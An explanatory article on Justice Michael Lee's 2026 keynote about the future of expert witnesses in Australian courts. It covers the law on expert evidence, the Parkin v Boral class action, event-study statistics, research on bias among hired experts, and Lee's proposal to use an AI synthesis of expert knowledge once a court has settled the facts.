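# Justice Michael Lee's 2036 prediction about expert witnesses and AI

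## What Justice Lee said, and what an expert witness does

An expert witness is someone a court allows to give opinions, not only facts, because of their specialised knowledge. Expert witnesses include engineers, doctors, accountants and economists, and in a large civil case each side usually has its own. Justice Michael Lee of the Federal Court of Australia called expert witnesses "an endangered species" in a keynote address to the Expert Witness Symposium 2026, at the Hilton hotel in Sydney. He also asked whether the traditional kind will survive the next decade, until about 2036.

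### The keynote

The public record of the speech is one news article, partly behind a paywall, in the trade publication Lawyers Weekly. *‘An endangered species’* (Taylor, 2026) describes an address in which Lee mixed judicial experience, jokes and a vision of 2036, and asked whether the system needs more than incremental reform. The article went online shortly after 5 am on Monday 2 November 2026, so Lee must have spoken on an earlier day.

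The audience included lawyers, judges and experts, people who earn part of their living from the practice Lee was questioning. The organiser was probably ExpertsDirect, a Sydney company that finds experts for lawyers. Its event page, *Expert Witness Symposium 2025*, lists the company as host of the previous year's gathering, the second in the series, at the same hotel. That program included sessions on AI in expert reporting and a live demonstration of experts under cross-examination.

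The word "prediction" comes from the headline. In the article itself, Lee "questioned" whether the traditional expert witness will survive, which is weaker than predicting that it won't. The headline also quotes the phrase "endangered species", which does not mean extinct, but omits the surrounding sentence that might show how seriously Lee meant it. In the traditional process, each side hires its own expert, who writes a report, answers the other side's report and then faces cross-examination. That process could disappear by 2036 while people with specialised knowledge continued to help courts in some other way.

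According to the article, Lee raised the question because the rising cost of civil litigation is shutting out ordinary individuals and small businesses, and expert evidence accounts for a significant part of that cost. He argued that the procedural steps around experts can become a needlessly costly cycle, so courts have to ask whether the usual way of getting expert help is worth the cost. If an ordinary middle-class person with a good claim cannot sensibly afford to pursue it, Lee said, the civil justice system "is, to that extent, a system which is failing". He had used the identical sentence on 22 August 2026 in an oration on AI and the common law, published as Lee (2026), *All the Right Notes*.

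Lee's other reported complaint is that problems with expert evidence so often come to light only after the parties have paid for expensive reports. These problems have been obvious for decades, and courts have introduced procedures to make experts more independent and to narrow their disagreements. Taylor describes AI as part of the background because it is changing how people analyse specialist knowledge.

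The unease is old. In 1960, Mr Justice Lavery of the Supreme Court of Ireland warned against the spread of expert evidence and asked that "a sense of proportion" should not be lost. Scottish Law Reports' *Evaluating the expert witness in the modern legal landscape* quotes his remark as one that judges have echoed ever since. Lee's suggestion that the remedy may have to go beyond repairs to the existing system is newer.

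Lee has seen the practice as both a lawyer and a judge. The transcript of his welcome ceremony, the Federal Court of Australia's *Ceremonial Sitting of the Full Court* (2017), records that he started in 1989 at a Sydney law firm now called Corrs Chambers Westgarth. He became a partner in 1995, left to practise as a barrister in 2002 and was appointed silk, the senior rank at the Bar, in 2011. He joined the Federal Court in 2017 and now also sits as an additional judge of the Supreme Court of the Australian Capital Territory.

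Much of his practice was in class actions (the Federal Court calls them representative proceedings), in which somebody sues on behalf of many people with similar claims. Speaking for the Bar at the ceremony, Mr N. Hutley SC said that Lee had for years been the country's leading barrister in investor class actions, and named Aristocrat, Multiplex, Centro and Treasury Wine Estates among his cases. The president of the Law Society of New South Wales recalled his reputation as "one of the great cross-examiners". Speeches at such ceremonies tend to be generous, but the list of cases is strong evidence of his experience. Investor class actions commonly depend on what a company's share price would have been if the company had told the market something sooner, and the parties hire economists to estimate it. So Lee spent years commissioning and attacking this kind of evidence before he had to decide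 cases on it.

### Why a court hears opinions at all

Witnesses generally may not give opinions in court. According to Scottish Law Reports, they may usually testify only to facts they have personally perceived, but experts are an exception. In the Federal Court, the rule against opinions comes from section 76 of the Commonwealth Evidence Act 1995, which bars using an opinion to prove the fact it is about.

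Take an apartment building with cracks in its walls, next to a site where a developer has dug a deep pit. A neighbour may tell the court that the cracks appeared the week after the digging began. The neighbour may not go on to say that the digging caused them. Working out causes from facts is the court's job, and a guess from someone no better placed than the judge adds nothing, except a risk that somebody will mistake it for knowledge. (The Act makes a small allowance, in section 78, for everyday impressions that a witness could hardly convey in any other way, such as how fast a car was going.)

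Section 79 makes an exception for experts. The rule against opinions does not apply where a person has specialised knowledge based on training, study or experience, and the opinion is "wholly or substantially based on that knowledge". More people fail the second condition than one might expect. Someone with a distinguished career meets the first condition, but does not meet the second if the opinion falls outside what that career taught them.

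The leading case is *Dasreef v Hawchar*, which the High Court of Australia, the country's final court of appeal, decided in 2011. Hawchar, a stonemason, had developed silicosis, a lung disease caused by breathing silica dust, and sued his former employer, Dasreef. An expert with long experience of industrial dust roughly estimated how much dust a worker would breathe while cutting stone with an angle grinder. The trial judge used the estimate to calculate Hawchar's actual exposure. The High Court held that the evidence could not support that use, because nobody had shown that the expert's training, study or experience equipped him to estimate that exposure reliably. Dasreef still lost its appeal, because other evidence was enough to make it liable.

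Under *Dasreef*, an expert report must set out the facts that the expert observed or assumed, and explain how the expert's specialised knowledge applies to those facts to produce the opinion. Otherwise, a court cannot tell whether the opinion is based on that knowledge or merely comes from someone who has it. The assumed facts are the expert's factual premises, so if the court later finds that they are wrong, the opinion is of little use, however good the reasoning.

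Experts are controlled by the rules on admissibility and by a duty to the court. The Federal Court's practice note on expert evidence, which sets out the court's published directions on how such evidence is to be handled, contains a code of conduct for experts. Under the code, an expert is not an advocate for anybody, and the duty to assist the court impartially overrides any duty to the party paying them. Every expert has to acknowledge the code in writing. An expert who changes their mind on an important point must promptly tell the client's side in a supplementary report. Experts must therefore be independent of the side that chose, instructed and paid them, and much of the procedure that follows exists to manage that tension.

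### From the briefing to the witness box

Suppose the owners of the cracked building sue the developer, and their solicitors want a structural engineer. (A dispute like this would more often go to a state court, where the steps are much the same.) The solicitors first have to find one, and the search can be rushed. ExpertsDirect, in a description of its own business, says busy lawyers look for experts at the last minute by searching Google and emailing colleagues. The company has a service to sell, but it presumably knows its customers.

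The solicitors then write the engineer a letter of instruction, with the questions they want her to answer, the documents they want her to read and the facts they want her to assume. She never saw the site during the digging, so she has to rely on the letter for the facts, for example that the pit was six metres deep by the first of March and that the walls were sound before then. The developer's solicitors write to another engineer and ask him to assume that the walls had already cracked the year before.

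This is where many disagreements between experts begin. A contributor to Oxera's *Using the ‘hot tub’*, drawing on experience at the Bar, recalls that the real dispute was often about the experts' different starting assumptions and had little to do with their conclusions. Each expert took instructions from the side that was paying, and nobody asked either of them whether they would agree with the other if the other's facts were true. Instead they argued about the assumptions, which was largely a waste of time because neither had first-hand knowledge of the facts.

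The expert then meets with the solicitors and barristers and prepares drafts. Lawyers have to be careful about how far they shape a draft. They may help the expert put the report into proper form, but they may not supply the opinion. In *New Aim v Leung*, a dispute about confidential business information, the trial judge rejected all of the written and oral evidence of the plaintiff's expert, largely because of the solicitors' part in preparing her report. New Aim appealed to an unusually large bench of five judges. K&L Gates' *Full Federal Court takes new aim at experts* recounts that the five found for New Aim in May 2023, and that one of the grounds they upheld was that the judge had been wrong to reject all of the expert's evidence.

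The finished report sets out the engineer's qualifications, her assumptions, her reasons, and the literature and tests she relied on. The developer's side serves its own report. Each engineer then writes a second report responding to the other's first. If new documents turn up in the meantime, the solicitors send supplementary instructions and the engineers write again. Lee lists these steps in the August oration, from the framing of assumptions through drafts and responsive reports to cross-examination, and calls the process "an elaborate apparatus".

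At some point the court orders the engineers to confer, normally without the lawyers. Australian lawyers call this meeting a conclave. Under the code of conduct, each expert must bring independent judgment to it and ignore any instruction to avoid agreement. The opposing experts then produce a joint report, which lists what they agree and disagree on. The Federal Court also has registrars who act as facilitators. Two of them took part in panel discussions for the profession in March and April 2026, which the Court advertised as *Tips and traps in expert witness conferences and joint reports in patent proceedings*.

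Lee has given such orders himself. In 2023 he was hearing Bruce Lehrmann's defamation suit against the broadcaster Network Ten, which wanted to rely on a lip-reader's report that it had served late. Lee was concerned about the delay but allowed the report, leaving its admissibility to be decided later. In the same order, according to Mondaq's *Lehrmann v Network Ten Pty Limited (Expert Evidence)*, he told the lip-reader to confer with any expert Lehrmann might nominate and to prepare a joint report. He allowed the late evidence because of the court's overarching purpose, which is to resolve disputes justly and as quickly, cheaply and efficiently as possible, and he stressed "justly". The order is a small example of how expert evidence accumulates, since allowing one report, for a fair reason, was likely to lead to a second expert, a meeting and another document.

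If the case does not settle, the engineers give evidence at trial. In the older form of hearing, they do so separately, sometimes days apart, and the other side's barrister cross-examines each of them. The barrister may challenge an engineer's qualifications or reasoning, but her assumptions are often easiest to attack. For example, the barrister may ask whether she would still blame the pit if the walls had cracked a year before the digging. An honest engineer will probably have to say no, or at least that she is less sure. The argument then returns to when the walls cracked, which is a question about dates and old photographs that does not require an engineer.

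The newer form is concurrent evidence, which lawyers call the hot tub. The opposing experts give evidence together and answer the same questions. CommBar Matters' *New High Court judge speaks about the use of expert evidence* describes it as generally the preferred method in both federal and state courts. In either form, the judge decides and may accept one engineer's evidence, parts of both or neither. A court can also bypass the parties' experts and send a question to a referee, a qualified person who investigates it and reports back. The court may adopt, vary or reject the referee's report.

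In the sequence described here, the two engineers produce at least four reports between them before they write down together what they disagree about. Lee was complaining about this sequence in the keynote. The speaker in CommBar Matters saw courts moving towards a different one, in which experts confer early, even to frame the questions, and then write individual reports only on the points where they still disagree.

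## Justice Lee's case against the present use of experts

In judgments of 2025 and 2026, Lee made three complaints about expert evidence: it costs too much, experts tend to reach whatever conclusion suits their side, and much of their analysis addresses questions that a sensible person could answer without it. He set out most of this in *Parkin v Boral*, an investor class action of the sort he used to run as a barrister.

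### The windows business

In May 2017, the Australian building products company Boral Limited bought an American one, Headwaters, in a deal worth US$2.6 billion. Headwaters had a business in Texas and Georgia that made windows, which Boral had never made before. In *Parkin v Boral Limited (Initial Trial Judgment No 1)*, Lee (2026) writes that finance staff in that business manipulated its accounts to make it look more profitable. Boral told the market about "certain financial irregularities" after the close of trading on 5 December 2019. Its shares closed at $4.92 that day and $4.61 the next, a fall of about 6%. In February 2020, after an investigation, Boral disclosed that it had overstated pre-tax earnings by US$24.4 million between March 2018 and October 2019.

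Two shareholders, Andrew Parkin and a family investment company called Martini, sued on behalf of others. The hearing took 17 days between August 2024 and March 2026. Lee's judgment of 13 August 2026 is 899 paragraphs long and does not finish the case.

A company listed on the Australian Securities Exchange must tell the market at once when it becomes aware of information that a reasonable person would expect to have a material effect on its share price. Shareholders who sue over a failure to do so must prove that the information existed, that the company was aware of it, that it was not generally available and that it was material. Information is material if it would, or would be likely to, influence the decisions of people who commonly invest in shares to buy or sell. The shareholders must also prove that the breach cost them money, usually by arguing that the company's silence kept the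 share price too high, so that everyone who bought in the meantime paid too much. Lawyers call this excess "share price inflation".

A court judges materiality ex ante, from the company's position on the day, without relying on what the market did later. It assesses loss ex post, by comparing what happened with what would have happened if the company had disclosed the information in time. Lee thinks experts are mostly unnecessary for materiality. He accepts that they can be useful for loss, but thinks their results are less exact than they look.

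### The professor and the bill

In February 2025, partway through the trial, Boral asked Lee to exclude the evidence of Associate Professor Jackson, an accounting academic whom the shareholders had hired to give an opinion on materiality. Boral accepted that Jackson knew accounting, but argued that accounting had little to do with the question and that he was actually relying on a large academic literature, whose authors nobody could cross-examine. He had also described American disclosure law to show that American research applied in Australia. Finally, Boral said that hearing his evidence would waste time.

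In *Parkin v Boral Limited (Materiality Evidence Ruling)*, Lee (2025) thought each of these points had some merit but admitted the evidence. Experts may rely on what others in their field have published, because nobody can personally check more than a small part of a science. He therefore proposed that the parties could use the articles to help the court understand the experts' opinions, but not as separate proof of the articles' contents. The summary of American law seemed accurate and harmless to him, and Boral could challenge it in cross-examination if it disagreed. The case already contained so much material that excluding one more report would save very little time. He doubted that the report had much value as evidence, but said he would keep an open mind about how much weight to give it.

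The ruling shows why admissibility rules are a poor way to control costs. By the time a judge hears an objection like Boral's, the expert has already written a report and the other side has usually paid someone to answer it. In this case the experts had also produced a joint report, so excluding the evidence would have saved some court time but not the cost of preparing the reports.

Lee also explained why the parties commission such reports. Shareholders' lawyers are nervous about asking a judge to accept an obvious point without evidence, so they hire "a member of the intelligentsia" to support it. The company's lawyers then dare not leave the report unanswered. If the case settles, the group members and the company bear the cost, and if it does not, the judge has to read everything. Both decisions are understandable, because a solicitor who lost on materiality after saving money on an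 expert, or after leaving the other side's professor unchallenged, would find it hard to explain that to the client. This is the most persuasive version of the complaint about cost, because it explains why the spending continues even when most of the people involved suspect that it achieves little.

Seven months later, in *R&B Investments Pty Ltd (Trustee) v Blue Sky Alternative Investments Limited*, a case he was managing, Lee (2025) wrote more bluntly that he had repeatedly watched parties pay very large amounts for opinions "no more insightful than applied common sense".

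The February ruling refers to "vast amounts of money" and to spiralling costs but gives no figure. Lee's impression deserves some weight, since he had by then worked on such cases for about 25 years, as a lawyer and as a judge. But it is still an impression, and it comes from the most expensive kind of litigation. In the keynote he was worried about ordinary people and small businesses with good claims they cannot afford to bring. An economist's fee in an investor class action, where a litigation funder may be paying the bills, is a poor guide to what the owners of a cracked apartment building have to pay an engineer. To know how much those owners would gain from cheaper expert evidence, one would need to know what share of their total bill goes to experts rather than lawyers.

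The individual stakes in *Boral* illustrate the problem of proportion. Martini bought 7,454 shares on 26 August 2019, the day Lee later found Boral should have spoken. If the entire 31-cent fall in December counted as loss, those shares would have lost about $2,300. Martini also sold 3,454 shares two days after buying, so its real loss on that purchase was probably smaller. Nobody would hire an economist over such a sum. A class action pools thousands of small claims to make them worth bringing, and this also makes it rational for both sides to spend heavily on experts.

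Experts were also far from the only cause of expense and delay. Lee attributed the slow progress of *Boral* to the availability of barristers and witnesses, his own calendar, an appeal about evidence, the time the parties wanted for written submissions, and appeals in similar cases. He criticised the shareholders for pressing a sprawling set of overlapping allegations when a much narrower one succeeded, and Boral for taking unsound technical points. Sprawling allegations lead to expert reports because an expert has to cover every version of the case. Some of the apparent problem with experts may therefore begin in the pleadings, the documents in which the lawyers set out what they intend to prove.

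### What a reasonable person would have expected

The argument that materiality needs no expert rests on the fact that the company has to judge it first. Its officers must often decide within hours whether bad news is material, with no time to commission a study. Lee described this setting as "the hurly-burly of real-time business decision-making" and complained that expert reports on materiality pay too little attention to it. His point can be taken further. If an expert needed months of research to establish that a piece of news mattered to investors, it would be hard to blame the directors for failing to recognise that within a day.

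In August 2026 he decided the question in *Boral* himself. The information was that about 18 months of manipulation, spanning more than one reporting period, had overstated the windows business's pre-tax earnings by millions of dollars. Boral replied that windows were a small part of the group. Lee accepted this as relevant context, but thought investors who learned of the manipulation would doubt the business's figures, the controls that had failed to catch it and the managers who had not noticed. The timing made this worse, because on 26 August 2019 Boral was announcing its annual results and forecasting that the next year's net profit would be 5 to 15% below the $440 million it had just reported. The news would have undermined that profit figure, on which the forecast rested. He concluded that common sense "overwhelmingly" indicated that the information would influence investors.

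Lee reached this conclusion without having to choose between the experts. He then compared it with what happened in December, when the truth came out. The share price fell sharply, and analysts at investment banks raised much the same worries he had identified. Jefferies thought the financial impact "arguably less important than the credibility impact", while JP Morgan was concerned that the unreliable figures had probably supported the case for building a new windows factory in Houston. Lee called this an imperfect cross-check and did not base his finding on it, though he said that silence from the analysts on these points would have given him pause.

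The analysts are specialists too. They wrote their opinions at the time, for clients who wanted to know whether to hold the shares, and neither party to the lawsuit had chosen them or told them what to assume. So the court did have some help from people with specialised knowledge, and nobody had to commission it for the trial. (Lee was careful not to treat everything they wrote as true.)

*Boral* was a fairly easy case, however, because few people would doubt that investors want to hear about a year and a half of manipulated accounts. Lee allowed that evidence of the market's actual reaction could be a useful check in marginal or especially complex cases. Those are also the cases in which judges are most likely to disagree about what is "common sense". Hindsight is another risk, because a judge who asks what a reasonable person would have expected in August already knows that the shares fell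 in December. An expert has the same problem, but at least has to write down a method that others can challenge.

### How an event study works

Loss is harder to settle by common sense. Shares fall for many reasons, and shareholders can recover only the part of their loss that the company's breach caused. The usual tool is the event study, which estimates statistically how far a share's return around an event differed from the return expected without it. American securities lawyers have used event studies for decades, and Australian lawyers adopted them in class actions at the beginning of this century.

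The economist first picks the event, such as an announcement, and the window around it, often a single trading day. Next comes a benchmark, usually a share index, and a stretch of ordinary trading before the event, from which to learn how the share normally moves with that benchmark. Fitting a straight line to those earlier returns gives two numbers. Alpha (α) is the share's average return on days when the benchmark does not move. Beta (β) is how much the share tends to move when the benchmark moves by 1%. With these, the economist predicts the return for the day of the event and subtracts it from what the share actually did:

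abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × benchmark return)

Share prices move for no visible reason, so some gap will appear on any day. The economist therefore divides the abnormal return by its standard error, which measures how large such gaps usually are, to get the t-statistic. By convention, a t-statistic above 1.96 or below -1.96 is statistically significant, meaning that a gap at least that large would occur less than one time in twenty if the event had made no difference.

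In an invented example, a company's shares fall 8% on the day it admits to a problem. Alpha is zero and the standard error is 2%. The shareholders' economist uses a whole-market index, and the company's economist uses a sector index.

| | Shareholders' economist | Company's economist |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Whole market | Sector |
| Benchmark return that day | −3% | −5% |
| Beta | 1 | 1.1 |
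| Predicted return | −3% | −5.5% |
| Abnormal return | −8% − (−3%) = −5% | −8% − (−5.5%) = −2.5% |
| t-statistic | −5 ÷ 2 = −2.5 | −2.5 ÷ 2 = −1.25 |
| Significant? | Yes | No |

Neither economist has made a mistake or lied, and both have respectable arguments. The company's economist can say that the whole sector fell that day and that the announcement should not be blamed for that. The shareholders' economist can answer that the sector fell partly because the announcement made investors wonder whether the company's rivals had the same problem, so adjusting for the sector index removes some of the effect the economists are trying to measure.

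The choice can change the estimated loss by millions of dollars. Suppose the shares had been trading at $10, and investors bought 20 million of them while the company was silent and did not sell them. The first result implies that they overpaid by 50 cents a share, or $10 million in total. The second economist's estimate is half that, but the company will argue that the loss is zero, because its economist could not distinguish the fall from chance.

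That last step is weaker than it sounds. Allowing for a margin of error of about two standard errors, the first economist's result is consistent with a true effect anywhere from roughly −9% to −1%, and the second's with anything from −6.5% to +1.5%. Although only the first result is significant, both are imprecise measurements of the same thing, and their ranges mostly overlap. Tests this imprecise also miss real effects. If the news had truly lowered the price by 3%, a test with a standard error of 2% would detect it only about one time in three. The standard error also depends on the model. Sector indexes often track a share more closely than the whole market does, and if that reduced the second economist's standard error to 1.2%, the t-statistic would be about −2.1 and the smaller fall would be significant too.

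In the August judgment, Lee drew on the academic literature to make the same point in general terms. He cited a 1997 survey by the economist Craig MacKinlay for the point that nobody can observe the return that would have occurred without the event, so it has to be estimated with a model. He also cited Kothari and Warner on what they call the joint-test problem. Every event study tests both whether something unusual happened and whether the model of normal returns is right, and it cannot fully separate the two. Lee wrote that the coefficients and confidence intervals give "an impression of mathematical precision" to an estimate built on assumptions.

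Other news released on the same day causes a different problem. Suppose the invented company admits to its accounting problem and cuts its profit forecast together. The first economist's −5% now combines the effects of both, and no choice of benchmark can separate them. The legal scholars Fisch, Gelbach and Klick, whom Lee also cited, point out that event studies have a limited ability to separate the effects of bundled news. Companies that have kept quiet for a long time tend to release bad news in bundles, because by the time the truth emerges there is usually an investigation, a revised forecast and perhaps a departing executive to announce with it. Lee observed that the breach itself may often be the direct cause of the difficulty in separating these effects.

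In the Blue Sky ruling, Lee added an objection about timing. Economists usually finish their event studies before the court has decided what the company should have disclosed, and when. If the shareholders allege five pieces of undisclosed information, the court could find any of 31 combinations proved, even before allowing for different dates. The economist must either model them all, at great length, or guess. Shareholders have proved a breach but failed to prove its effect on the price because their study did not match the breach that the court found. Lee concluded that in some cases it may be better to decide whether there was a breach before considering loss.

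### What the August judgment left open

He took that course in *Boral*, against the wishes of both sides. The shareholders wanted him to decide everything at once, while Boral wanted him to hold off on any decision until the High Court had ruled in a similar case against the Commonwealth Bank.

Lee found that Boral had broken the disclosure rule from 26 August to 5 December 2019. By 26 August, at least two of its officers ought to have learned the substance of the information while preparing the annual results. He also found that some of Boral's statements about its performance had been misleading, the earliest from 25 February 2019. The shareholders failed to prove an earlier breach of the disclosure rule. Parkin had bought the last of his shares on 18 February, a week before the earliest conduct that Lee found unlawful.

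In the judgment, Lee did not decide whether any of this caused loss or, if it did, how much. Boral had attacked the evidence of the shareholders' economist, Dr Voetmann, as irrational and full of errors. It had also argued, in substance, that shareholders cannot prove loss in such a case without an event study that isolates the effect of the information in question. Lee was sceptical of this general argument, which he thought made event studies almost compulsory. He noted that courts decide on all the evidence before them, and the United States Supreme Court held in 2021 that judges assessing price impact should consider qualitative as well as quantitative evidence. He emphasised that he had formed no view on whether Dr Voetmann's study was reliable, so it would be wrong to cite *Boral* as a case in which a judge rejected the economists' evidence.

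*Boral* is also an awkward illustration of one of Lee's own complaints. He wrote that in almost all securities class actions the applicant's event study finds a significant abnormal return and the respondent's finds the opposite. In *Boral*, the economists on both sides, Voetmann and Dr Unni, agreed on the part of the exercise that depends on benchmarks and betas. They put the abnormal return on 6 December 2019 at about −6.8%, and nobody disputed that the fall was statistically significant. The parties disagree about how much of the fall to attribute to the breach, which a better regression is unlikely to settle. Boral's December announcement was more precise than anything it had to disclose in August, and it came with news of a continuing investigation.

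Lee was waiting for guidance from the High Court in the case known as *Zonia*. The Commonwealth Bank had not told the market about failures in its anti-money-laundering systems, and its shares dropped when the financial crime regulator, AUSTRAC, sued it in August 2017. In 2025 the Full Court of the Federal Court, which hears appeals from judges like Lee, held that the bank had breached its disclosure duty but that the shareholders had not proved loss. Maurice Blackburn, a law firm that acts for shareholders in such cases, explains that the shareholders' argument depended on "economic equivalence" between AUSTRAC's announcement and the information the bank had held back. The Full Court found no such equivalence. News that a regulator is suing a bank is worse than news of the failures alone, so the drop in share price after the suit does not measure how far the price would have fallen if the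 bank had disclosed the failures.

The shareholders appealed. The High Court of Australia's case page, *Zonia Holdings Pty Ltd v. Commonwealth Bank of Australia* (2026), lists the questions they raised. One was whether the Full Court should have decided if there was any loss before assessing its size. Another concerned the facilitation principle, under which a court does its best to estimate a loss when the defendant's wrongdoing has made exact proof difficult. A ruling in the shareholders' favour would have made event studies less decisive and rough judgment more acceptable.

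The High Court made no such ruling. On 2 December 2026 it found unanimously for the bank on a different ground and did not need to decide anything about causation or loss, according to Australasian Lawyer's *High Court rules for Commonwealth Bank in shareholders' continuous disclosure class actions* (2026). The court held that the information the shareholders relied on was incomplete and misleading. For instance, they had emphasised that the bank lodged 53,506 reports of large cash transactions late, but left out that these were at most 2.3% of all such reports and that a single coding error, since fixed, had caused the problem. Lee and the parties in *Boral* will therefore have to deal with Voetmann's study without the guidance he had put the case on hold to get.

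The High Court's decision in *Zonia* may also disturb the part of *Boral* that Lee thought he had finished. Australasian Lawyer reports that the High Court found the Full Court wrong to treat the completeness of the information as part of the inquiry into materiality, because a judge must test completeness first. In *Boral*, Lee had said the Full Court's approach was consistent with his own earlier analysis, and predicted that the appeals were unlikely to affect the central question he had to decide. Boral may now argue that the information he found it should have disclosed was incomplete. That argument may well fail, since he considered the small size of the windows business and still thought the news material. But *Zonia* also shows a risk in replacing experts with common sense. Experienced judges considered the same failures by the same bank and disagreed about whether it had broken the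 law. Economists did not cause that disagreement, though it was partly about the legal test.

Lee proposed to send *Boral* to mediation before an experienced former judge. One reason was that further litigation about loss would be expensive and uncertain for both sides, largely because the dispute over the expert evidence was unresolved. He also hesitated to formally declare the breach, which could prompt an immediate appeal before loss was decided. Splitting a case can lead to such an appeal, as in *Southernwood v Brambles Limited (No 6)*. When Neskovcin (2026) approved a notice and registration process for group members in that case, an appeal from the liability judgment was already pending and their claims were still unresolved.

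### Do experts lean towards the side that pays them?

Lee wrote that a cynic might compare duelling event studies to the medical reports that plaintiffs and insurers used to put before the District Court in personal injury cases. Without accusing anyone of dishonesty, he said the studies differ because the models leave room for choice, because economists choose their windows and control variables after seeing what the price did, and because some of their assumptions come from the people instructing them.

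Cases that reach trial can exaggerate how often experts disagree, though. If a company's own economist reports that the announcement caused a large fall, the company has a strong reason to settle, and no judge sees the report. If the shareholders' economist finds no effect, the shareholders may never sue. The pairs of studies that reach court are therefore more likely to conflict, even if every economist is neutral.

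An experiment can get around this by assigning experts to sides at random. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same set of offenders' case files and score each offender on two standard tests used to assess the risk of reoffending. The only planned difference was that some experts believed they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence.

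The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average prosecution expert rated an offender as riskier than about 80% of the defence experts did. That is a big effect from such slight pressure, without a career of repeat business. "We were surprised by how easy it was," Murrie said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. The bias was stronger on the test that left more to the expert's judgment, a checklist for psychopathic traits, than on the more standardised one. This fits Lee's suspicion that discretion allows partisanship, and an event study involves plenty of discretion.

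The experts did not see the bias in themselves. After the study, the researchers sent participants their scores so that they could compare themselves with the others. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports Murrie's account that people, when asked who was most vulnerable to the bias, typically pointed to somebody in a different line of work. An expert who believes she is neutral can honestly sign the Federal Court's code of conduct, but the code will do little to correct any bias she has.

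Experts may also differ before anyone hires them. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed American forensic psychologists about cases in which the defendant could face the death penalty. She posted questionnaires to 962 psychologists, and 206 who practised in places with the death penalty answered all the important questions. About two-thirds would work for any of the prosecution, the defence or the court. Eighteen would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and their support for the death penalty averaged 2.04 on a nine-point scale, against 3.33 among those willing to work for anyone. None would work only for the prosecution, so Neal's hypothesis held in only one direction. She also measured what people said they would do, not what they did, and on an unusually moral question. Her survey doesn't show a similar pattern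 among economists who think that companies get away with too much or that class actions are exploitative, though it's easy to imagine one.

Later experiments have produced weaker results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 people with training in legal psychology a summary of a child sexual abuse case and asked them to assess how credible the allegation was. They randomly assigned participants to work for the defence, the court or the accessory prosecution (in Germany, a victim who joins the prosecution as a party). The side did not significantly affect the credibility ratings, but participants working for the defence gave more attention to evidence that undermined the allegation. Half the participants had to assess each piece of evidence against each competing explanation in a grid, which had no significant effect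 on the ratings or on which evidence they stressed.

More than half of Otzipka and Volbert's participants were students, and only ten were certified specialists in legal psychology, so Murrie's study is the better guide to working experts. Still, the German result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to cure the bias with training or checklists. Otzipka and Volbert also describe two earlier attempts to produce the bias by giving participants a letter from one side or the other. One succeeded, and the other found no detectable effect. Another study they review found the bias mainly in ambiguous cases, where no strong evidence favored a particular conclusion. Disputes that reach trial with experts on both sides are often ambiguous in this way.

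These experiments studied psychologists in criminal cases, who don't run regressions or work for listed companies. They make it likely that being hired by one side affects some experts' opinions without their noticing, but how much it affects economists is a guess. Disagreement by itself is also poor evidence of partisanship, because economists disagree even when nobody is paying them to take a side. In *Nonstandard Errors*, Menkveld, Dreber, Holzmeister and colleagues (2024) had 164 research teams test the same hypotheses on the same financial data. The teams had no client or opponent, yet their estimates differed considerably, and by more than the researchers expected. Feedback from other researchers narrowed the differences. A court that appointed a single neutral economist would remove the client's influence, but it would get only one of the many estimates economists might reach, and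 nobody would be responsible for telling it about the others.

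## His alternative: settle the facts first, then use a referee or an AI system

Lee's remedy mainly changes the order of work. At present the parties buy opinions first, and the court decides later whether the assumptions behind them were true. In the Sir Harry Gibbs Memorial Oration of 22 August 2026, Lee suggested that in some cases a court could decide the facts first, then get the specialist knowledge from a source other than two hired experts, possibly an AI system.

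### The model in the oration

The proposal takes up about a paragraph of a long speech, and Lee offered it as something one can "at least imagine". It has five steps:

1. The court decides the factual premises. If it can't settle on one version, it sets a limited range of versions that an opinion may assume.
2. A suitably designed AI system collects what the relevant field knows about the question and produces an AI synthesis, an account of that knowledge whose sources everyone can identify.
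3. The parties look for errors in the synthesis and may challenge the material behind it.
4. Where a genuine controversy remains, the parties may call human experts.
5. The judge decides the case.

In the case of the cracked apartment building, the judge would first hear from the neighbours, the builders and anyone who had taken photographs, and decide whether the walls had been sound before the digging started. At least one of the two engineers' reports would then serve no purpose, because it would assume something the court had found to be false. The AI system would assemble what engineers know about how a pit of that depth, in that kind of soil, affects the building next door. Lee prefers this order because, in his experience, disputes between experts usually stem from their factual assumptions.

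A court sometimes needs expertise to settle the facts. If nobody photographed the walls, the best evidence of when they cracked might be the dirt or old paint inside the cracks, and the court would need an engineer to interpret it. The judge also has to know which facts matter before deciding them, and might not realise that the groundwater mattered as much as the depth of the pit. Lee confined his alternative to cases where the real controversy is about the factual premises, which avoids some of these difficulties, but he didn't explain how a court would recognise such a case at the start.

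The fourth step will probably determine whether the model saves money. Lee had explained in *Boral* why lawyers dare not leave the other side's professor unanswered, and they would also want to answer a synthesis that hurt their client. If a party could call an expert whenever it said a controversy remained, most parties would, and the synthesis would just be added to the old process. A judge with the power to refuse could prevent that, but the refused party might appeal. Lee does not say in the oration who would decide.

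Lee expected that in many cases only a qualified human expert could sensibly supply the knowledge, and he denied that the aim was to replace experts with a machine because it was cheaper. The parties and the court would need to be able to find the sources of a synthesis and test its reliability. He saw no reason why these problems should be "insuperable", but he proposed no solutions.

Lee's firmest limit was that some judgments must stay with a human judge, even if both parties would accept a machine's decision. He disagreed on this point with Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of England's most senior judges. Lee drew on Aristotle's distinction between scientific knowledge, technical skill and practical wisdom. Calling conduct dishonest or a response proportionate means evaluating it, and he argued that no amount of information can replace that evaluation.

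This division leaves out a kind of professional judgment, such as an economist's choice of a sector index over a whole-market index. That choice is neither a fact to look up nor a decision about what justice requires. Lee assigned information to the machine and evaluation to the judge, but it is unclear which of them should make such choices.

One of the oration's two other proposals for AI was a court-controlled tool for people without lawyers. It would ask them what orders they wanted, which facts and legal propositions they relied on and what evidence they had, then produce an organised summary linked to their original material. The litigant could correct the summary, and the tool must not silently drop an argument because it seemed weak. Lee thought a court could buy access to existing commercial models through a secure portal and specify what material a model may use and for which tasks.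 This was the closest he came to describing how the technology would be set up, and an AI synthesis of expert knowledge would presumably need a similar arrangement.

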